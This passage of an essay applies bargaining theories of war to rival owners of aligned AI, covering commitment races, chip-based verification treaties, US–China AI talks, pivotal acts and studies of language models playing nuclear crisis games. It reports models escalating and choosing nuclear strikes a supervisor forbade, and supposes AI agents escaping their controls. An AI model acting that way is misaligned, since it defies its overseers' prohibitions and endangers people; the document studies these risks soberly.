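Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this reasoning to the United States, asking how it could assure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A peaceful record is weak evidence of how the country would act if nobody could resist it, and a penalty that looks large now might seem trivial after years of very rapid growth. New American leaders will also take office, and overwhelming power might change the current ones.

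Doubt can help keep the peace. Patell and Guest note that a rival may be unsure whether AI can bring such dominance, whether the United States will achieve it, and whether the United States would abuse it. If the rival gives each of these a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones happen, the chance of all three is 12.5 percent. If all three happening is worth nothing to the rival and every other outcome is worth 50, peace is worth about 44 on average, more than a war worth 40. The rival would attack only if it put the chance of all three above 20 percent, so promises could be enough even if they are far from fully reliable.

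The model also fails to explain some wars. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) object that Fearon's and Powell's models predict rising states will stay peaceful because they gain by waiting. Yet Germany and Japan were both rising when they entered the Second World War. An owner whose AI is pulling ahead may therefore be less patient than B in the example.

### When peace gives the rival an opening

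Owners who might gain from a surprise attack are like the two gunslingers in Fearon's analogy. Each gunslinger would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot.

In the example with A and B, suppose attacking first raises either side's chance of winning from 50 percent to 65 percent. Each side then needs at least 65 − 10 = 55 to leave the other alone. Together they need 110, but there is only 100 to divide. No deal can satisfy both sides once a surprise attack raises the attacker's chance above 60 percent.

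Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been enough to start a war by themselves. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks such advantages matter mainly because they narrow the bargaining range and make every other problem harder to solve. This is less reassuring if AI might create a large first-strike advantage within months, since nobody would have experience living with it.

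Owners may also argue over things that give them power. If A gives B a tenth of its AI chips to settle a dispute, B will be better placed to demand the next tenth. In Fearon's model, this need not lead to war if each concession shifts power only slightly, because the stronger side can take a little at a time. In Powell's version, war occurs when a single concession causes a large shift in power. Giving up one more batch of chips would probably not shift power that much, but giving up the only factory that can make them might.

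Rivals may also fight because keeping the peace is expensive. If A and B must each spend 15 on defenses to deter the other indefinitely, each one's half of the prize falls in value from 50 to 35, and each would do better by fighting a war worth 40 that removes the threat. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the permanent cost of deterring the Soviet Union might "drive us to war" or into dictatorship. A and B could avoid this by both disarming, but only if each could trust the other not to rearm.

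### Prizes that rivals cannot divide

Fearon's third explanation is that some prizes, such as the throne of Spain, cannot be divided. He finds this less convincing than the other two, because rivals can usually pay each other, trade one issue for another, or take turns. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without fighting.

Powell goes further and argues that such cases are commitment problems. If a war would give each side a 50 percent chance of the throne, tossing a coin would give them the same chance without the destruction. But the loser of the toss could still go to war. An AI could run a fair lottery, but peace would still depend on the loser accepting the result.

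Rival owners could divide the first superintelligence's income, its computing time or the right to veto its use, though some may see control of it as indivisible. The harder problem is again that the owner with physical control might break a promise to share.

### The causes that better AI might not remove

Clifton builds on Fearon to list the reasons perfectly rational agents could end up in a conflict that is bad for all of them. The main ones are private information, an inability to make binding promises, and miscoordination. Clifton separately considers agents that do not see conflict as bad for them.

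Rivals can miscoordinate even when their promises are perfectly binding. Suppose A and B each program their AIs, before hearing from the other, to fight unless they get at least a certain share of the prize. Each can insist on 55 percent of the prize or on 45 percent. If both insist on 45, they split the prize equally, but if both insist on 55, they fight because their demands add up to more than the whole prize.

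| | B insists on 45 | B insists on 55 |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists on 45** | 50, 50 | 45, 55 |
| **A insists on 55** | 55, 45 | War: 40, 40 |

Insisting on 55 is the better choice for A if it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to insist on 45. If both owners reason this way and are wrong, neither can back down. Clifton suggests commitments with a fallback, so that if the first demands clash, the AIs move to another round of bargaining. The fallback helps only if the owners build it in before they make their demands.

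Clifton warns that making promises more credible can make threats more credible too. An owner that could not bluff convincingly before might now threaten its rivals more often.

Clifton gives three reasons why AGIs might fight even if they could eventually solve the problems of secrecy and trust. First, building an AI that rivals can inspect may take time, and an owner that stops to do it may fall behind. Second, AIs may learn to start destructive wars before they learn to verify one another's promises. Third, some facts about an agent's willingness to fight may be too complex for anyone to check. The first two are especially serious for the five owners, because their most dangerous years may come before their AIs are good at making peace.

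The list holds up fairly well for the agents it describes. Clifton's full version also includes prizes that rivals can neither divide nor assign by lottery, which Powell would count as another commitment problem. More importantly, the list covers only rational agents, each with a single set of goals, so it omits owners that ignore their advisers and governments whose ministers want different things.

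*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance partly determines whether a particular war begins. An AI that understood the bargaining problem perfectly might therefore be unable to predict whether its owner would be at war next month.

### Causes that lie in the owner

An obedient AI adopts even its owner's worst goals, including spiteful ones. Spite narrows the bargaining range because each side dislikes what the other receives. If A and B each count half of the other's share as a loss to themselves, the range shrinks from 40–60 to about 47–53. If they count all of it, only an equal split remains.

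Honor and ideology can have a similar effect. An owner may refuse to share a holy city on any terms, or prefer ruin to a public concession. Clifton calls an agent unforgiving if it would rather punish its rival forever than accept less than it demanded. Refusing to give in can also be calculated. Fearon notes that a small nation may fight a war it expects to lose in order to show others that it is hard to conquer.

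AI could also exaggerate such motives. Clifton points out that an AI that infers its owner's wishes from the owner's behavior may copy hostility the owner would regret on reflection. Training AIs to outscore their opponents, rather than to do well, could encourage spite. An AI with spite of its own would not be fully aligned, but its owner might mistake the spite for loyalty.

In other cases, the person who decides on war doesn't suffer the harm it causes. Fearon thinks these cases are very important in practice, but he sets them aside to treat each state as a single decision-maker. Powell shows how a ruler can gain from a war that hurts the country. Suppose a ruler keeps 80 percent of the country's wealth while in power and 20 percent after losing power, and the other figures are as follows.

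| | Expected wealth of the country | Chance that the ruler stays in power | Expected wealth of the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50 | 40% | 22 |
| Best deal the rival would offer | 60 | 40% | 26.4 |
| War | 40 | 90% if the country wins | 29.6 |

In this version, defeat leaves the ruler with nothing, so the whole expected value of war comes from victory. The ruler still prefers war to any deal the rival would accept. An AI serving the country would advise against the war, while one serving the ruler would recommend it and help plan it.

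### The case that the risk would rise only a little

Some people think that aligned AGI would not greatly increase the chance of war. One argument for this view is about two states that fully control their own AGI and each want more power relative to the other. According to the argument, AGI could make war cheaper and hidden digital attacks would make peace agreements harder to enforce, but other effects would outweigh these.

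If progress is fast, one state gains a permanent lead and the other can do little about it. A leading state might want to attack a weaker rival that was about to overtake it, but the rival's nuclear weapons would make that too dangerous. Even without a war, the result could be tyranny, since few states with unchecked power have been benign.

If progress is slow, neither state gets far enough ahead to make an attack attractive. Each may avoid using its best AI for fear that the other will capture and copy it. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1958 that races for better weapons lead to war less often than races for more weapons, because a breakthrough can always change who is ahead. Defense may also gain the advantage when both sides invest more, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. The states might then settle into constant digital harassment, with each act too minor to detect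 or to justify a war.

The case for optimism is weaker when progress is fast. A state that is already hopelessly behind may have no reason to fight, but Powell's condition applies earlier, when the state can still fight and expects to fall behind. Nuclear weapons prevent an attack only if both sides expect them to keep working. A sudden breakthrough could be safer in one respect, because a rival that doesn't foresee it has no time to attack first.

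The argument for slow progress depends on states knowing roughly how strong their rivals are. If they keep their best systems secret and can't detect intrusions, they may misjudge their relative strength and go to war, as Russia and Japan did in 1904.

Critics have also questioned the assumptions. One suggested that the main players would be teams of developers, some of whom have friends at rival companies and would not want to bomb them. But a government would probably notice a company gaining that much power and try to take control. Another critic argued that an AGI may stay aligned only up to a certain level of power. Rivals that each made their AGI a little more powerful to keep up would then lose control of it, perhaps before any of them had decided to go to war.

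## Agreements and coalitions that AI could help enforce

Two owners who would both gain from a deal may still fight if one of them could later profit by breaking it. Inside a country, courts reduce this problem by punishing people who break contracts. The five owners have no court, but unlike earlier rivals, they could let software make some of their decisions, and a rival can inspect software more thoroughly than a president's intentions.

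### Programs that read each other's code

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed what this openness could achieve in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which A and B get 3 each if both hold back and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its victim gets 0. This time, each owner submits a program that reads the other program's code and then makes the move. Suppose A submits this one:

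*If the other program's code is identical to mine, hold back. Otherwise, defect.*

If B submits the same program, the codes match and both owners get 3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. A is in the same position, so neither can gain by changing its program. Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium even though the owners play only once and nobody punishes anyone afterward.

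Tennenholtz proved that programs like this can sustain any outcome, even a very unequal one, that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. But both owners submitting programs that always defect is still an equilibrium, so the owners would have to agree on which programs to use. Requiring identical code is also fragile, because one extra space in B's copy would make both programs defect.

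*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) removes the need for identical code. Its basic program works like this:

*Search for a proof that the other program will hold back against me. If there is one, hold back. Otherwise, defect.*

When two such programs meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 gets them out of the circle:

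1. Let S be the statement "both programs hold back."
2. If S had a proof, both programs would find it and hold back, so S would be true.
3. Anyone who can read the two programs can prove step 2.
4. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.
5. So S has a proof, both programs find it, and both hold back.

The two programs can differ in length, language and style. Each holds back only after proving that the other will too, so a defector cannot exploit either one as long as the proof system proves only true statements.

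Barasz and colleagues gave their programs unlimited time to search. The AI researcher Andrew Critch later proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited time, and showed that these programs can also cooperate if the limit is high enough. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) examined a program that seems friendlier, since it cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other, for the reason given in the five steps above, with "both programs defect" as the statement S. An owner who chose this more trusting program out of goodwill would therefore get the worse result.

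### From short programs to real AI systems

These results assume that each side runs the code it shows. B could show A a peaceful program and run a different one. A chip can help by producing a signed record of the software loaded on it, but then A has to trust the chip.

Large AI models are also much harder to read than a two-line program, and nobody can prove how a neural network with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers will behave in a crisis. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) replaces proof with simulation. His program holds back unconditionally with a small probability, say 5 percent. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. When two of these programs meet, every chain of simulations eventually ends with one that holds back, so both hold back. A program that always defects would get only 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 ×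 1 = 1.2 against it, compared with 3 for holding back. But to simulate B's AI, A would need a working copy of it, which B would be very reluctant to hand over.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write programs for games of this kind. Some of the programs were cooperative and others deceptive. The experiment suggests that today's models can use transparency to cooperate, but the models read short programs, not one another's networks.

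The hardest problem is that an intent-aligned AI lets its owner correct, retrain or replace it, so its promises are only as reliable as the owner's. To make a binding promise through its AI, an owner would have to give up enough control that the AI would keep a treaty even when ordered to break it.

### Racing to make the first threat

An AI that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. Kokotajlo described this danger in *The Commitment Races Problem* (2019). Suppose two owners, A and B, both claim a mineral deposit worth 100. Each owner can either irrevocably program their AI to fight unless they get 80, or wait to see what the other does.

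| | B waits | B binds itself |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| **A binds itself** | 80, 20 | War: 0, 0 |

If A binds itself first and B sees it, B accepts 20, because the alternative is a war that leaves it with nothing. So each owner wants to be first. If both bind themselves before either can see the other do so, they fight.

When neither owner can tell who will be first, the game has an equilibrium in which each binds itself with a probability of 60 percent. The expected value of binding is then 0.4 × 80 = 32, and the expected value of waiting is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 20 = 32. War breaks out 36 percent of the time, when both bind themselves, and each owner expects 32 instead of the 50 it would get if both waited.

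Kokotajlo worries that owners and their AIs gain by making commitments before their rivals do, and the sooner they commit, the less they have thought about the consequences. Either side may even be better off not knowing what its rival has done, since a threat has no effect on someone who never hears it. If both sides reason this way, two very intelligent AIs could be stuck with commitments they made when they were much less intelligent.

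Clifton's proposal of commitments with a fallback is one remedy. In 2013 Yudkowsky proposed another, rejecting unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose A and B are dividing 100, and B thinks an equal split is fair. If A demands 80, B accepts with a probability slightly below 50/80, or 62.5 percent. A then expects slightly less than 50, so it gains nothing by demanding more than half. If A sincerely believes that 55 is fair and demands that, B accepts about 90 percent of the time, so an honest disagreement seldom leads to war.

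Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) suggest that owners could instead make a clash less harmful. A and B tell their AIs to bargain exactly as they would have, but to carry out a milder substitute for war if their demands conflict. A clash then leaves each side with 10 instead of nothing. Neither side loses bargaining power, because neither AI negotiates differently. Each owner would still have to verify that the other's AI will accept the substitute.

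All of these remedies work only if the owners adopt them before the threats begin.

### What states would have to verify

States could make agreements about AI without inspecting each other's models if they could inspect each other's hardware. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes what a treaty to restrain AI development would involve. States would ban training runs above a set amount of computing, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers, and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that makes the computing limit easier to evade, such as ways to train a model across many small sites. Each state would need to confirm that its rivals were complying. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mutual distrust.

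Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose putting some of the monitoring inside the chips. A small extra processor in a tamper-resistant case would let a chip's owner prove facts about how the chip has been used, such as that no training run exceeded the limit. The processor could also enforce rules by blocking forbidden computations.

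Neither China nor the United States would trust a security processor made by the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could build its own and that every chip could carry both. If the two processors produced different outputs, the chip would lock. Inspectors would also take finished chips apart at random. If they examined one chip in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised chips, but only a 1 percent chance if there were ten. Sampling is therefore useful against a secret training run, which would require many compromised chips, but much less useful against the theft of a finished model, which might require only one.

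### When cheating pays

Aarne and Petrie also model whether two rivals would keep such an agreement. Keeping it is worth 1 to each side. If either side cheats, the agreement collapses and a race begins. Winning the race is worth *U*, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If the race ends in catastrophe with probability *d*, and otherwise whoever cheated first wins with probability *p*, keeping the agreement is better when

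*U* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1

If the other side detects cheating immediately, *p* is close to 50 percent. The longer the cheater goes unnoticed, the higher it gets.

| Value of winning (*U*) | Chance of catastrophe in a race (*d*) | Cheating pays if the cheater's chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 67% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% |

Aarne and Petrie consider the values in the first row reasonable and conclude that fast detection could keep an agreement stable. They acknowledge that the result is very sensitive to the value of winning, and that it is unrealistic to treat losing the race as equal to catastrophe. If losing the race is worth 0.2 instead of 0, the threshold in the first row falls from 74 to 70 percent.

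In the model, fear of catastrophe helps hold the agreement together. Alignment removes one of the main catastrophes, losing control of the AI, so an owner that trusted its AI completely would have one less reason to keep the treaty. War and deliberate misuse would remain, so *d* would not fall to zero.

The type of agreement also affects *p*. If chips only report violations, a state can break the rules whenever it likes, but its rivals can respond just as quickly. If chips enforce the rules, no state can suddenly abandon them, but a state that secretly found a way around the enforcement would have unrestricted chips while its rivals' were still locked. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect agreements based on reporting to be more stable in most cases. The exception would be if a few hours of unrestricted computing were enough to win, which they do not currently find plausible.

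### Guarantees for the side that is behind

A treaty that prevents accidents would not reassure a state that is falling behind, because its rival could still become overwhelmingly strong without an accident. Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of promise that might help.

A balance-of-power guarantee keeps any state from getting too far ahead in AI. States could cap the computing used to train models, though better algorithms would still let capabilities grow. They could require the leader to share its best models in a form that others can use privately but cannot copy. Or each bloc could hold a veto over the other's chips through licenses that expire unless both sides renew them. Aarne and Petrie compare this veto to a less violent version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because the side that is behind could stop the leader without sabotage or missiles. Tracking the supply of ordinary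 chips would be enough to enforce a cap on each country's total computing, without the need for special chips.

A sovereignty guarantee lets the leading state keep developing AI but rules out certain uses of its advantage. The leader might promise, for example, not to build missile defenses that would defeat its rival's nuclear forces. States can write rules for weapons they foresee, but checking for weapons they did not foresee might require monitoring a country's entire research system.

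The leading side would prefer to offer a sovereignty guarantee, because it would give up less. The side that is behind has reason to refuse, because by the time somebody invents a weapon that the treaty does not cover, that side may be too weak to demand anything better. It should therefore press for a balance-of-power guarantee while it still has military and economic leverage, though the leader may see least need to grant one then.

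### How long restraint remains possible

All these plans depend on AI requiring large numbers of chips that states can find. Barnett lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and classes five as almost impossible to reverse. One is continued progress in algorithms. By published estimates, the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slower rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today, a number inspectors can find, would take about 41 after five years. At the faster rate, it would take about three after two years, and inspectors would have little hope of finding them.

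Another is creating a model that is itself catastrophically dangerous. Training it may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model is gone. Barnett also counts models that can automate AI research as dangerous, because they could produce more dangerous successors and would make restrictions on human researchers much less useful.

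Barnett says nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and therefore recommends acting early. Governments could track chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, and develop monitoring technology now, without yet deciding to halt anything. These measures would cost little compared with a halt. However, concentrating chips also concentrates power. Barnett's proposal to sell access to computing through a few large data centers would make a treaty easier to enforce, but it would also make everyone else more dependent on the owners of those data centers.

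If the argument is right, the five owners have limited time to reach an agreement. They might manage it this year, while the only projects to cover are five large, visible ones, but it might be impossible once thousands of people can run an equally capable AI at home. Alignment would not give them more time, because the treaty would also have to prevent reckless people from having obedient AIs.

### What the United States and China have agreed

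Washington and Beijing are talking about AI risks, but they have not agreed to any limits that either can verify.

The United States and China held an AI dialogue in September 2026, while President Trump was publicly rejecting new guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). During President Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to hold the dialogue regularly and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House did not define what counts as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance."

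After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. Days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

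The heads of leading American AI companies made separate promises to their own government on September 29, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The Accord commits the companies to internal monitoring, outside audits and oversight by their boards, but creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) that Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House is considering whether to give the Accord legal force.

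| Commitment | Can a rival check it? | What happens to a violator? |
|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | Only if it learns of the incident some other way | Nothing agreed in public |
| Human involvement in major military operations | No method announced | Nothing agreed in public |
| White House Accord | Outside auditors check US firms | No legal penalty |

None of these commitments would stop a rival that wanted to break it. The American chip restriction is the measure that constrains China, and it is not an agreement.

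A non-binding commitment can still be useful if both sides want to keep it. If an American AI agent escaped its controls and began attacking Chinese computers, both governments would want Beijing to know that Washington had not ordered the attack. A channel for communicating about such incidents could prevent a war that neither government wants. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues for narrow cooperation of this kind, since containing AI-enabled cyber incidents doesn't require either country to trust the other or slow its own development.

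The promise to keep humans involved is harder to honor in wartime, when a side that lets AI act alone may gain a few decisive seconds. Aarne and Petrie suggest that special chips could one day prove that a drone requires human approval. They call the idea speculative, partly because an army could replace the chip once a war began.

If the White House turned the Accord into law, the law could bind the two American companies among the five owners, but it would not restrain the Chinese company or either government.

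### Should anyone plan to stop everyone else?

If agreements are too weak, one owner might try to end the danger with a pivotal act. Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, argues that AI developers should not even plan for this. He accepts that AGI could cause human extinction and that other projects will probably produce an unsafe AGI if the world lets them continue, but he doesn't think the first developer of a safe AGI should therefore destroy the others' hardware. He argues that long before a company has AGI, it will have surprising capabilities that it can demonstrate to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology.

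The plan would also do harm before anyone carried it out. A company that intends to attack its competitors will find it hard to cooperate with them, and its own staff may come to distrust one another. As employees change jobs, competitors will learn of the plan, fear for their safety and race harder. Once the company has a powerful AI, it will be under pressure to act before anyone can stop it.

Readers replied that Critch had misidentified the disagreement. They said that people who favor pivotal acts usually expect governments and the United Nations to remain unconcerned, and that telling them humanity should handle the problem does not help if nobody can persuade humanity to do it. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," one wrote. Another thought many supporters of a pivotal act would agree that it will probably fail, but think regulation is even less likely to work.

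Events since 2022 partly support each side. Governments now take AI seriously enough for presidents to discuss it, as Critch hoped. But the talks have produced no limits on development, and the American government explicitly opposes global control of AI. His point about fear holds up better than his optimism about regulation. In a world of aligned AIs, a rival can't tell preparations for a benevolent pivotal act from preparations for a first strike, so it has the same reason to attack first in either case.

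Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as when an AGI escapes or a country builds one irresponsibly, but he objects to AI companies being the ones to do it.

A coalition could carry out a pivotal act with fewer of these problems. In the earlier example, an owner with an independent 90 percent chance of disabling each of four rivals had a 66 percent chance of disabling them all. If three of the five owners act together, they have only two rivals to disable, and the same odds against each give them an 81 percent chance of disabling both. Coalition members need not fear the attack as long as they trust one another afterward, but the two owners outside the coalition have even more to fear.

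Kokotajlo wants countries to coordinate in governing AGI development. He says this would create a single hegemon only in roughly the way the UN Security Council is one, and he thinks it could work even if attacking is easier than defending. Countries could coordinate through a standing body like the Council, but a reader pointed out that any of the Council's five permanent members can veto its decisions, and that Russia and the United States have done so to protect themselves or their allies.

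The damage a veto does depends on what happens when members disagree. In the Security Council, disagreement means nobody acts, so a veto protects an aggressor. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that would run new kinds of AI research only after all the major states had signed an approval. If those states disagreed, the existing limits would stay in place, so a veto would block development while enforcement continued. This protects cautious members, but a state that had found a way around the limits could veto the update that would fix the problem.

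Requiring unanimity would also slow decisions. If each of five members independently approved 90 percent of reasonable proposals, all five would approve only 59 percent of them. Requiring four votes would let 92 percent pass, but four members could then impose a decision on the fifth.

### When there is enough for everyone

Owners might accept such limits if they expected to gain more from peace than from victory. Eric Drexler makes this case in his talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. Advanced AI could make every major power far richer than it is today, and fighting for a larger share would then risk a great deal to gain relatively little.

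The argument assumes that each additional unit of wealth is worth less than the one before. Suppose two owners each have 1 unit of wealth, and each tenfold increase in wealth is equally valuable to an owner. They can divide the gains from AI equally, or one can try to take everything. If the attempt fails, the attacker is left with the 1 unit it has today.

| Total wealth after AI | Each owner's half | Confidence needed to try to take everything |
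|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 37% |
| 20 | 10 | 77% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 91% |

When the total grows to 2,000, sharing makes each owner a thousand times as rich. Taking everything would only double that, so an owner should not try unless success is almost certain.

Even in the last row, an owner would need only about 50 percent confidence if it values every unit equally. The same is true of an owner that cares mainly about its share of the total, because a larger total doesn't change the value of a half share to that owner. States often judge military power by relative share, since a country a thousand times richer than today is still in danger if its rival is a million times richer.

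Drexler's argument gives owners a good reason to want an agreement but doesn't make anyone's promises more credible. Owners would also fear falling behind well before the wealth arrives. Tan's proposal to share the prize has the same credibility problem, because the winner may stop sharing. An agreement therefore needs both the large gains Drexler describes, which make cheating less tempting, and verification, which makes it safer to wait for those gains.

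### When a coalition becomes a single power

A coalition of all five owners would be a singleton, in Bostrom's terms, only if it could enforce its decisions on its own members.

In a defense pact, each owner keeps its own chips and weapons and can leave, so the world is still multipolar. The pact's stability depends partly on whether some members could do better by regrouping. If five members divide 100 units equally and a majority can change the division, any three could exclude the other two and take 33 each. The excluded pair could then offer one of the three 40 and keep 30 each. Some majority can always gain by changing the division, so the pact needs either a rule that makes the shares difficult to change or members strong enough to deter others from excluding them.

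Suppose that five rival owners need a license from a joint body for every AI chip, and that four of the five can vote to withdraw a license. The body can then shut down any single owner's AI, so all five answer to a single power on AI.

If withdrawing a license requires all five votes, no owner can lose its chips without its consent. The members remain independent of one another, but if they agree to stop an outsider from building a sixth AI, the outsider faces a single power and may see the arrangement as much like a cartel.

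A coalition's stability also depends on how quickly a member can leave. Aarne and Petrie point out that a country able to make its own chips could gradually abandon the rules by producing unrestricted ones. If that takes three years and the other members can stop it within one, its right to leave means little. But if it can rearm in a month, before the others can respond, the coalition is still an agreement between rivals and will last only as long as each of them prefers it to the alternatives.

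## Experiments with AI agents acting for rival sides

Researchers can now have AI systems play rival states, companies or traders and watch what they do. The systems are language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, and each one gets a role, a goal and a list of possible moves. These games can test narrow claims from the theory, such as whether talking prevents a first strike or whether both sides stay restrained once they know when the game will end, but they can't show how five real owners would behave.

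### Simulated nuclear crises

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of invented countries, with options ranging from trade deals to nuclear attack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five escalated early on, sometimes without warning. Peaceful moves were more common than violent ones, but most of the models occasionally chose a violent or nuclear attack. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found similar behavior in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes that a supervisor had forbidden.

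*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the most detailed study since then. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a side's choice with a more violent one, and only that side knew it was an accident.

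At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action that an accident escalated into all-out war.

No model ever chose any of the eight options that were concessions, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and attacks did little to make a rival back down, with the other side de-escalating after only a quarter of the 268 such moves.

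Many news reports presented the 95 percent figure as proof that AI is bloodthirsty. The forum essay *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that even the most aggressive model used nuclear weapons in at most 11 percent of its actions. Both figures can be right. An average game had about 16 turns and about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 10 percent chance of being a nuclear attack, 96 percent of games that long would include at least one. The 95 percent figure, which counts whole games, is more relevant to stability because small risks add up when repeated, as a small yearly risk of war does over a century.

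No one appears to have repeated Payne's experiment exactly. The closest check is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which asked eight American and Chinese models for advice on 151 nuclear-policy scenarios. It varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, no model recommended using nuclear weapons more than 2 percent of the time, but the share of answers recommending either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 to 23 percent.

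These models look far more restrained than Payne's, but they answered separate multiple-choice questions and never faced a rival that retaliated. Even a 2 percent chance of choosing a nuclear attack at each decision would lead to one in nearly half of games with 31 decisions.

The advice also varied when a model was asked the same question more than once. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis questions, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

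### Comparisons with people

In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their behavior depended strongly on how the scenario was framed.

A newer study, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), had less clear-cut results. It gave six models the same briefings and options as groups of graduate students in four exercises, three about international tensions and one about a wildfire. The models made the same choice as the students between 25 and 54 percent of the time in the first round, and between 16 and 33 percent in the second. Both the models and the students chose harsher actions in the second round. The models mostly justified their choices in terms of cooperation and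 stability, even as those choices became more severe.

A game's design can also make peaceful outcomes more likely. In *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025), language models proposed moves for the two sides in the Cuban missile crisis, and a program worked backward from the possible endings to find each side's best move. In 60 runs, 93 percent of the resulting paths ended in de-escalation. But the game was based on a famous crisis that ended peacefully, and each path had at most four moves.

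Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models provide evidence about models, not about how people would handle a nuclear crisis. They find the escalation unsurprising because models learn from published strategy, which contains much more about threats and resolve than about how to back down. Governments also exaggerate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, and express their doubts in private meetings that are missing from the models' training data.

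This is a strong objection to using the games to predict human wars, but a weaker one to using them to predict what kind of advice an owner would get from its AI. Better training might correct a bias toward threats, though an owner would first have to notice the bias.

### Two players, three players and a known end

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) removed the crisis story and kept only the choice to attack or do nothing. Any attack ends the game, and the outcomes are ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model each played 20 games of every version, for 320 games. The last column below comes from Chupilkin's counts of how many agents attacked in each war.

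| Version of the game | Games ending in war | Agents that attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, length unknown | 65% | 49% |
| Three agents, length unknown | 81% | 62% |
| Two agents, exactly ten rounds | 100% | 83% |
| Two agents that can exchange messages | 43% | 26% |

With a third agent, the share of agents that attacked rose from 49 to 62 percent. War would have become more likely even without this rise, because there was one more agent that might attack. In their written reasoning, agents in this version put more weight on striking before another agent did. These results support Herd's worry about growing numbers of owners, although three copies of a model playing a game with two moves are very different from five governments and companies.

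Knowing the length of the game had the largest effect. War broke out immediately in 60 of the 80 games with a known end. In the tenth and final round, there is no future cooperation left to protect, so each side should attack. Each side can foresee this, so restraint in the ninth round protects nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real rivalries seldom have a fixed end, but an owner that expects its rival to become unbeatable next year is in a similar position.

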